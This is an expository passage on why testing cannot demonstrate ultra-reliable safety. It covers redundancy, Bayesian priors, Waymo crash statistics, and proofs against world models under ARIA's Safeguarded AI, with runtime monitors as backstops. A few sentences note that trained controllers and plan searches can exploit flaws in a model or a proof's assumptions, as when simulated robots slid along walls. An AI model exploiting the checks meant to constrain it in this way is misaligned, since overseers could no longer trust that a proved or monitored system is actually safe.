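Growth models are still useful for planning tests. Zhao and colleagues fitted several to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. A disengagement is an occasion when a human driver takes over from a self-driving test car. The best predictions of the median distance to the next disengagement were 7,000 to 8,000 miles. But Zhao and colleagues reject such models for safety decisions because the models can't detect a bad update until the car fails.

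### Redundant software

Engineers protect aircraft against hardware failures by installing several copies of a component. They can try the same with software by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. The system then fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input.

If each version fails with probability *p* and the failures are independent, the system's failure probability is about 3*p*². If *p* is one in a million, the system fails with probability 3 × 10⁻¹² per input, or about once in 100 million hours at one input a second. Testers could measure *p* with a few million inputs, so ultra-reliability seems achievable if the failures are independent.

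However, different programmers often make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli can say only that the failure probability in the example is between zero and about 1% per hour.

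Testing the assumption that software versions fail independently is as hard as testing the system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together only about once in 3 billion hours, so the assumption is badly wrong. But a century of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Experiments therefore can't establish independence for ultra-reliable software, although they can disprove it for unreliable software.

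Redundant software can still be worth having. Burns and Littlewood note in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that even Knight and Leveson's versions were, on average, considerably more reliable in combination. But it is difficult to work out how reliable a particular combination is.

### Testing faster than real time

Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system acts rarely and each test is quick, engineers can test centuries' worth of use in a short time. The table shows the average wait for a failure at the same target of one failure per billion 10-hour missions, if each test takes a tenth of a second.

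| How often the system receives an input | Average test time to a failure |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

This doesn't help with flight control, where inputs arrive ten times a second. Slower systems also tend to do more work per input, and testers have to check every answer, so a tenth of a second per test is optimistic.

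Testing could help the warehouse engineers bound the failure rate of the separate circuit that cuts the arm's motors before the gripper leaves its workspace. Suppose the arm needs the circuit once in 10,000 picks, or about once every 17 hours. A test rig that triggers it every ten seconds would complete 3 million demands in just under a year. If the circuit never failed, the 95% upper bound would be one failure in a million demands, or about six in 100 million hours of operation, which is within the ultra-reliable range. The result depends on the rig producing realistic demands and on the circuit resetting fully after each one.

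### What other evidence can add

Also in 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked whether evidence other than testing could make up the difference. As Zhao and colleagues recount, they had likewise concluded that testing alone would take infeasibly long. An assessor who starts with a uniform prior over failure rates, and then sees *T* hours without a failure, should put the chance of surviving another *t* hours at

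*T*/(*T* + *t*).

After 10,000 good hours, the chance of another 10,000 is only 50%.

Evidence other than testing, such as the quality of the development process, the record of earlier products and mathematical proofs, can justify a better prior. For ultra-reliability, nearly all the confidence has to come from this evidence. Ten thousand failure-free hours are only 1% more likely if the failure rate is one in a billion hours than if it is one in a million, so they give an assessor little reason to favor the lower rate.

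Assessors can use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much prior confidence reduces the testing they need. Suppose an assessor wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours, and is already 90% sure that it is a hundred times lower than that. The assessor then needs about 755 million failure-free hours, a quarter of the 3 billion that the standard bound requires. Ten copies running continuously would take 8,600 years to accumulate those hours. To need only 10,000 hours, the assessor would have to be 94.99995% sure of the lower rate before testing.

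Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on history, by asking what share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, were free of dangerous faults. If all 29 of 29 earlier systems were free of them, the assessor can be 95% confident that at least 90% of such systems are. But showing that just one of those systems fails less than once in 100 billion hours would take 300 billion hours of operation without a failure. Zhao and colleagues describe the problem of justifying strong enough priors as unsolved.

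### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply two modest numbers without assuming that two programs fail independently. Their system has a complex channel A, which will sometimes fail, and a channel B so simple that it may have no faults at all. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. Then

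P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect).

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B has a fault is settled when engineers build it, while A's failure depends on which demand happens to arrive. Once the two probabilities are known, these events are independent. The formula also assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

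In the earlier example, a worker reached into the warehouse arm's workspace once in 10,000 picks, and 300 staged reaches put a 1% upper bound on the chance of a strike per reach. If the engineers add a simple light barrier that cuts the motors, and an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that its design has a fault, the bound on strikes falls from one in a million picks to one in 100 million. Establishing the lower bound by direct testing would take 300 million picks, or 57 years for one arm.

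The one-in-100-million figure is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the barrier's design is perfect and it prevents every strike, and a 1% chance that the design is faulty and workers could be struck as often as once in a million picks at every warehouse that installed it.

The assessor also has to estimate both probabilities, and a single misunderstanding could make both estimates too low. Burns and Littlewood argue that engineers can avoid this problem for one kind of failure, missed deadlines, by measuring channel A's running times and calculating channel B's from a model. They assume that the deadlines are right, since a deadline too late for safety would defeat both channels. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, extend the approach to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

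### Extrapolating from near-misses

Near-misses are more common than accidents, so engineers might measure those and extrapolate. **Extreme value theory** describes how the largest values of a quantity are distributed. For many quantities, the chance that a value already above a high threshold exceeds it by more than *y* is approximately

(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how quickly the chance falls. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ). Burns and Littlewood mention that engineers use this kind of extrapolation to predict a program's longest running time from measurements.

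Suppose the gripper comes within 50 millimetres of the edge of its workspace in 60 of 6,000 picks, and the fitted scale is 5 millimetres. The chance of crossing the edge depends heavily on ξ:

| ξ | Chance of crossing the edge, per pick |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | zero |
| 0 | one in 2.2 million |
| 0.2 | one in 24,000 |

With 60 near-misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.13, so the data can't distinguish between these values. The extrapolation also assumes that crossings have the same causes as near-misses, but a broken position sensor could send the gripper over the edge without a near-miss first.

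Counting near-misses is simpler, but engineers then need to know how many near-misses occur per accident, and that ratio can differ between systems. Waymo's published crash figures illustrate this. Its cars had about 183 crashes with an injury and 3 with a serious injury or death, a ratio of 61 to 1. Its benchmark for human drivers implies about 1,024 and 58 over the same distance, or 18 to 1. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones instead of three, and the same method could underestimate serious crashes for another system.

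### Expanding in stages

Engineers can also start with a few machines and add more as the safe record grows. Salako and Muhammad describe a later method by Bishop and colleagues, "confidence bootstrapping", which uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how likely a system is to run for a limited further period without failing.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the arm has no fault that could cause a particular catastrophe, and the arm has operated safely for some period. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty arm would have got through that period. The chance of getting through another period of the same length is

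(0.9 + 0.1*x*²) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*).

This probability is lowest, at 97.4%, when *x* is about 0.49. So whatever the fault's failure rate, the assessor can be at least 97.4% sure that the next period will be safe too. For a period ten times as long, the figure is 92.7%. An assessor with a uniform prior would be only 50% sure that an equal period would be safe, and 9% sure for one ten times as long.

The owners could run ten arms for a year, then double the total operating time at each stage. Ten doublings would take them from 10 arm-years to about 10,000. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably show up early, while few people are near the arms. But the worst-case chance of a catastrophe at some stage is still 10%, because expanding slowly doesn't remove any faults.

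### 271 million driverless miles

Self-driving cars have now driven distances that once seemed unattainable. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 275 million miles without a death to match the human fatality rate. They called such distances impossible to drive before release. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly all of them after it opened its driverless service to the public in 2020.

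There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They had 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets, a reduction of 82%. The 95% interval is roughly 79% to 85%, accounting only for random variation in Waymo's count. The human figure includes an allowance for crashes not reported to the police, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. It also found that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

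The record on serious crashes is good too. Three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of 2.9 such crashes per 100 million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 21.

Waymo's cars still haven't driven far enough to settle the question for deaths alone. The company acknowledges this and doesn't report deaths separately. At the 2013 national average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on Waymo's rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly too high to show that its cars match the average. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. That is 32 times the distance Waymo has driven.

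Small counts also make it easy to reach opposite conclusions. A 2026 article in the newsletter Changing Lanes disputes a New York report that put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. One incident makes up a third of the report's statistical case. If that means there were three crashes in total, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 times the ride-hail rate.

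Waymo's figures also combine many software versions. Suppose the latest version has driven 10 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 38 injury crashes over that distance, so seven would be convincing evidence that this version is safer. But human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes, and a version no safer than them would have a 12% chance of having none. The figures exclude freeways and come from cities with little snow. Waymo describes this evidence as retrospective and uses other methods, including simulation, to decide whether to release new software.

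### Rate, exposure and time

By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of λ per hour takes about 3/λ hours of operation without a failure. A larger fleet accumulates these hours faster. The table shows the failure rates that one year of continuous operation without a failure can rule out.

| Machines | Failure rate ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | one in 29,000 hours |
| 10,000 | one in 29 million hours |
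| 1 million | one in 2.9 billion hours |

Testing alone can bound very rare failures, but usually only when a great many machines are in use, so the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. If the true failure rate is exactly at the bound engineers hope to establish, they should expect about three catastrophes while collecting the evidence. For fatal car crashes, that would be about three deaths in 275 million miles, the same number that human drivers would cause over that distance.

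Testing a large fleet helps less if one cause can affect every machine at once. Ten thousand robot arms running for a year accumulate about 88 million hours, but they pass through each calendar date only once. If a software fault stops the safety circuits on a particular date, all the arms lose their protection together, and the hours logged before that date give no sign of the fault.

Some catastrophes can happen only once, such as an explosion that destroys the only plant of its kind. Engineers have no other plants like it to learn from, and they need to prevent the first failure. After thirty years of safe operation, they could be 95% confident only that the chance of an explosion is below 10% per year.

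## Does proving safety against a world model avoid the need for impossible amounts of testing?

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, it can show that the angles of every flat triangle add up to 180 degrees without anyone measuring a triangle. If engineers could prove in the same way that a robot arm never strikes a worker, they might avoid the billions of hours of testing that ultra-reliability seems to require.

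Proving that a physical machine is safe requires a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings, called a **formal world model**. The proof shows that the machine is safe in the model. Whether that conclusion holds in a real warehouse depends on how well the model describes the warehouse.

### From open agencies to Safeguarded AI

In December 2022 the software engineer David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, posted *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It proposes dividing an advanced AI system into separate parts for learning a model of the world, planning with that model, and acting. (The name comes from Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which argues against merging planning, decisions, work and auditing into one opaque process.) A checking program would have to prove that a plan met formal safety requirements in the model before anyone carried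 it out. The proposal assumes, among other things, that people can build and understand a sufficiently accurate model, and that computers can check plans against it with a reasonable amount of computation.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, widened this into a family of approaches with three components:

- The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
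- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that holds in the world model.

For the warehouse arm, the world model might give the strength of the motors and the maximum speed of a worker's hand. The specification might forbid the arm from touching a hand while moving. The verifier would then check the arm's controller against every situation the model allows.

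Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide. A trained black-box simulator, such as a video-generating model, is Level 1. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at Level 4, the model comes with a proof that it follows from the laws of physics.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to these ideas through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The first plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within proven limits, and to demonstrate it on a system such as an electricity grid or a supply chain. Nine teams received funding to work on applications (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

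The plan changed in May 2026 with Ammann's second thesis, in *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to open-source tools that let AI agents write formal models and proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove that working software and hardware are secure. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

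### What remains to be tested after a proof

If the verifier proves that the warehouse arm never strikes a worker in the model, then the failure probability in the model, *s*, is exactly zero. No amount of simulation could show that. Three million simulated picks without a strike would show only that *s* is below about one in a million.

The real failure probability can still be as high as *s* + μ, where *s* is the probability that the arm fails in the model and μ is the probability that it fails in reality but not in the model. When *s* is zero, all the remaining risk is in μ. The proof doesn't show how large μ is, so the engineers have to test the model instead of the controller.

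That might look like an easier job. A pick either ends in a strike or doesn't, but engineers can compare the model with reality at every time step. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *T* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ᵀ.

Suppose the engineers watch *n* picks of *T* steps each and the model is never wrong. That is *nT* successful checks, so the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on ε at about 3/(*nT*). The probability of at least one error during a pick is then at most

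*T* × 3/(*nT*) = 3/*n*.

Counting each step as a separate check doesn't tighten the bound for a whole pick, because the number of steps cancels out. Sixty picks of 200 steps give 12,000 checks, which bound ε at 0.025% per step. Over 200 steps that adds up to 5%, the same bound that 60 picks without a strike would give without a model. Even 5% is optimistic, because it treats the 12,000 checks as independent, which they are not if a problem at one step makes a problem at the next more likely.

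Testing the model can even take longer than testing the controller. Suppose the arm harmlessly strays outside the model's limits once in a thousand picks. Direct trials could eventually show that strikes happen less than once in a million picks, but checks of the model could never bring the bound on the strike rate below one in a thousand. The engineers could widen the model's limits to include the harmless cases, but that would make safety harder to prove.

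Even a free, instant prover would leave μ at 3/*n*. Ammann expects AI agents to produce proofs at unprecedented speed and scale, but that would only make it much easier to establish that *s* is zero.

### Where a saving could come from

Checking the model step by step uses the same 60 picks as before. To do better, engineers need evidence from another source or a reason to believe that results from one condition hold in others, and a formal model can provide both.

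Much of the world model may already have far more evidence behind it than any test campaign could provide. Engineers testing a brake, for example, don't need to check Newton's laws again. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories of physics are completely accurate in some domains, so a proof based on those theories would be trustworthy as long as the system stayed within those domains.

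The model can also allow a range of behaviours instead of predicting exactly what will happen, but the verifier then has to prove safety for all of them. For example, it is much easier to support the claim that a floor gives *at least* a certain grip than to predict the grip at every spot. The open agency architecture uses the same idea on a larger scale, with a set of models that its author hopes will include one close to reality.

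Testing components separately does not reduce the number of tests each one needs. Suppose a safe stop depends on five components, and each passes 3 million tests without a failure. If their failure probabilities added up to more than one in a million, the chance of passing all 15 million tests would be less than 5%. This bounds the total at one in a million with 95% confidence, the same bound that 3 million failure-free tests of the whole machine would give. Component tests are more practical, because a bench can test a relay several times a second and the supplier may already have records from other customers. But the sum leaves out failures that arise only when the components work together.

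The largest potential reduction in testing comes from using one model for many controllers. Testing 100 versions of the arm's software with 3 million picks each would take 300 million picks. The engineers could instead check one model once and use it in a proof for every version. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the cost of guarantees to fall as developers reuse models and specifications.

But a new controller can take the machine into conditions that earlier ones avoided, and automatic training can produce controllers that exploit the model's mistakes, as when navigation robots learned to slide along simulated walls. A commenter on the open agency post raises the same worry about proofs, because a search for plans that satisfy a theorem can favor plans that exploit flaws in its assumptions. The model therefore has to be valid for anything a controller might do.

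### A robot that must stop before a line

Suppose a small mobile robot carries packages away from the arm along a lane. The robot must never cross a line at the end of the lane, because workers walk beyond it. A neural network drives the robot, and a separate guard applies the brakes when the robot gets too close to the line.

The world model makes four claims:

- The robot never exceeds 2 metres per second, because of its gearing.
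- The brakes take hold within 0.3 seconds of the guard's signal.
- They then slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second.
- The position sensor is never wrong by more than 10 centimetres.

The robot can travel at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres before the brakes take hold, and 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre while stopping. Allowing 10 centimetres for sensor error, a guard that brakes 1.7 metres from the line always stops the robot in time. This proof covers every driving program because it doesn't depend on the neural network.

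In 60 test stops, the brakes take hold in 0.1 seconds and slow the robot by an average of 4 metres per second every second, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The margins are generous, so the robot usually stops about a metre before the line, and the owners lose the use of that metre of lane.

The limit of 2 is ten standard deviations below the average, but the engineers can't get a strong guarantee from statistics alone. Even if they knew the average and standard deviation exactly, without knowing the shape of the distribution they could guarantee only that no more than 1% of stops fall below the limit.

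Knowing the physics reduces the number of trials needed. A heavier load, a slicker floor or more worn tyres can lengthen a stop but not shorten it. So the engineers test the robot with its heaviest load, its most worn tyres and oil on the floor, and it still slows by 2.6 metres per second every second. Those few trials cover all the lighter loads, drier floors and newer tyres, which ordinary testing would have to sample.

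They don't cover a broken brake or a spill more slippery than oil. The engineers have to count those, but they can spread the work over every robot with the same brakes. If 1,000 robots each make ten full-force test stops a day, they complete 3 million in 300 days. With no stop outside the model's limits, the 95% upper bound is one in a million per stop. (The stops aren't fully independent, because a bad batch of brake pads could affect many robots at once.)

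The engineers still need the 3 million trials, but they can run them without putting anyone at risk. The results also remain valid after the driving software changes, unless an update makes the brakes wear out faster.

### The same robot among people

If the line is removed and workers can walk in the lane, the specification requires the robot to be stationary before anyone reaches it. At full speed the robot needs 1.3 seconds and 1.6 metres to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers about 2 metres in that time, so the guard must brake when the person is 3.6 metres away. For someone running at 5 metres per second, the distance is about 8 metres.

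A worker may step out from behind a shelf half a metre from the robot. If the world model includes this possibility everywhere, only a stationary or barely moving robot can satisfy the specification. If the model excludes it, the proof succeeds, but its value depends on how rarely workers step out this close. Engineers can count these events with cameras, without waiting for an accident, but showing that they occur in fewer than one in a million encounters requires observing about 3 million encounters.

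The count can also go out of date as workers get used to the robot. Dalrymple and colleagues note that drivers may likewise become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

The robot must also detect the worker. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, separate two parts of a world model. The domain model describes how things move, and engineers can often write it down and check it. The local model describes what is currently around the machine. In a self-driving car, machine learning builds the local model from camera and other sensor data.

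Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but it classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A perfect formula for stopping distance doesn't help if the car fails to identify what is moving into its path. They conclude that nobody yet has an adequate way to assure this kind of perception.

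Hazards missing from the model are an even bigger problem. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification, but a proof can't show that the engineers included them all. If the model treats packages as solid boxes, the proof doesn't cover the bursting package described earlier, and ruling out such dangers takes as many ordinary picks as before.

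The specification can leave things out too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents in San Francisco in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. A car could do that while obeying a specification that forbids only collisions.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, criticizes guaranteed safe AI on similar grounds in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds says a world model hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

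The 3/*n* bound supports this complaint, but moving the testing problem can be worthwhile. In the lane, the proof moves it from a neural network that changes every month to brakes that stay the same for years, though among people much of it moves to perception and human behaviour, which are at least as hard to test as the original system.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that neural networks with billions of parameters are far too large to verify, and that proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the real network. These are strong objections to proving things about the network itself, but Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid them by checking the network's proposed actions without explaining how the network works, as the guard at the line does.

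Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) uses a Mars landing to show how little a software proof may cover. Engineers verified that the Perseverance lander's software wouldn't fail because of bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

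Dickson also argues that the most serious threats from AI involve people, and that nobody can measure people in enough detail to model them. After years of work, researchers at Google had mapped a millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes of data. Supporters reply that a model has to be sound, meaning that reality stays within its limits, but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a robot that stops for pedestrians needs an upper limit on their speed but doesn't need a map of their brains.

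That reply works where nature sets a useful limit. It doesn't help predict whether a chatbot's answer will mislead someone, since almost any answer might. Dalrymple accepted much of this point in the original criteria for ARIA's applications. A suitable problem had to be "known in principle", with a solid scientific understanding behind it, and "predictable in principle", so that small measurement errors don't make the forecast useless.

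In DNA synthesis, whether a safety proof is feasible depends on the claim being proved. Dickson says that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body over years. A commenter on Dickson's post calls this unfair, because the proposal was to check narrower questions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes both a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens, which seems feasible, and a bound on the risk of harmful use for any given sequence. Dickson's objection applies to the second proposal. Checking against a list of known pathogens is easier, but the list doesn't cover new ones.

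Even a correct proof applies only if the actual machine matches the one it describes. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether the circuits are the ones described in the proof or contain a defect or a back door. Ammann's thesis treats this as an open problem. For the mobile robot, it could mean checking that a repair shop hasn't fitted cheaper brake pads.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. They add that if no model is accurate enough to guarantee a property, then presumably no method can. This is too strong for modest targets. An engineer can bound a failure probability at 1% with 299 trials without a failure and no model of the physics, as long as the trials represent actual use. But writing assumptions down is still useful, because a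 machine can then check some of them while it is running.

### Switching to a simpler controller

A **runtime monitor** compares sensor readings with what the world model allows and switches control to a simpler backup if they conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for guaranteed safe systems, and Ammann's thesis describes certifying the main controller, monitor and backup together. The backup has to suit the job. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but switching off a car's controls on a motorway would cause a crash.

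The monitor allows engineers to use a model that is sometimes wrong. Let *v* be the probability that reality leaves the model during a run, and *q* the probability that the monitor and backup then fail to prevent harm. The probability of harm from model errors is

*v* × *q*.

If reality departs from the model once in a thousand runs and the target is one accident in a million runs, *q* can be as high as one in a thousand. Engineers can demonstrate this by staging 2,995 departures from the model without an accident. For a target of one in a billion, they need about 3 million. They also have to bound *v*, and the staged departures have to resemble the real ones, including those nobody has thought of.

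The monitor can detect some departures from the world model, such as a worker running or a wheel slipping, but it can't detect that the brakes are too weak until the robot brakes hard. By then there may be no safe fallback left, which is another reason to make daily test stops.

A sensitive monitor also raises false alarms. If it raises one on just 0.1% of time steps, it will interrupt 18% of runs that last 200 steps. Engineers can loosen its limits to reduce false alarms, but it will then react later to real problems.

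Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that engineers can assure by conventional methods from guards that themselves depend on machine learning. A drone that must stay within a fixed block of airspace can have the first kind, because ordinary navigation equipment shows where it is. A guard for a self-driving car usually has to recognise other road users, so it relies on machine learning and has the same weakness as the system it guards.

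A simple emergency brake, which carmakers could use instead, addresses only forward collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that these are only one kind of accident, and cite a US study that sorted crashes into 37 categories. In tests, the automatic brakes on ordinary cars gave some protection against rear-end crashes but none against side-on crashes at junctions. A brake that triggers too easily can also interfere with safe driving, so engineers have to design the main system to avoid setting it off.

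Multiplying the failure rates of the main system and its guard assumes that they fail independently, which is as hard to test here as it was for redundant software. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that some situations are hard for every system to interpret. Suppose each system fails once in 10,000 demands, but the guard also fails in 1% of the cases where the main system fails. Both then fail together once in a million demands, a hundred times more often than if they were independent. To show with 95% confidence that the guard fails in no more than 1% of those cases, engineers would need to see it work in 299 main-system failures without failing once, and that many failures would take about 3 million demands to occur naturally.

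### Which systems need less testing

Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They prefer to trust the machine-learning parts as little as possible and surround them with simpler systems. The two approaches overlap for a machine like the robot at the line, where a short proof about a simple guard shows that the neural network's mistakes are harmless. The approaches differ on how far such proofs can extend to complicated surroundings.

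A proof can also support a claim that testing alone can't. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that aircraft makers examine the design closely enough to be confident that it has few or no faults, then do a feasible amount of testing. If a proof raised an assessor's confidence that a system has no dangerous fault from 95% to 99%, the worst-case chance of surviving a further period ten times as long as the system's failure-free record would rise from 96.4% to 99.3%. The proof can justify that added confidence only if the assessor is about as confident in the model and the specification.

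| System | What the proof can rely on | What engineers still have to count or check |
|---|---|---|
| Software component | The rules of the programming language and the processor | Hardware faults, and attacks outside the assumptions |
| Robot behind a line | Mechanics, and worst-case brake tests | Broken brakes, extreme spills and sensor faults |
| Robot among workers | Mechanics, and limits on walking speed | Missed people, sudden movements and unlisted hazards |
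| Car in mixed traffic | Vehicle dynamics | Perception errors, other road users and unlisted hazards |

Software needs the smallest world model, because people designed both the program and the machine that runs it. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Researchers now funded by ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call must therefore state which attacks their proofs cover and what those proofs assume.

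Engineers can sometimes change a physical machine's job to make its safety easier to prove. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track, so that it no longer has to recognise pedestrians and other traffic. The designers would then have to show that a fence keeps people off the track, which is much easier than predicting what people will do on the road.
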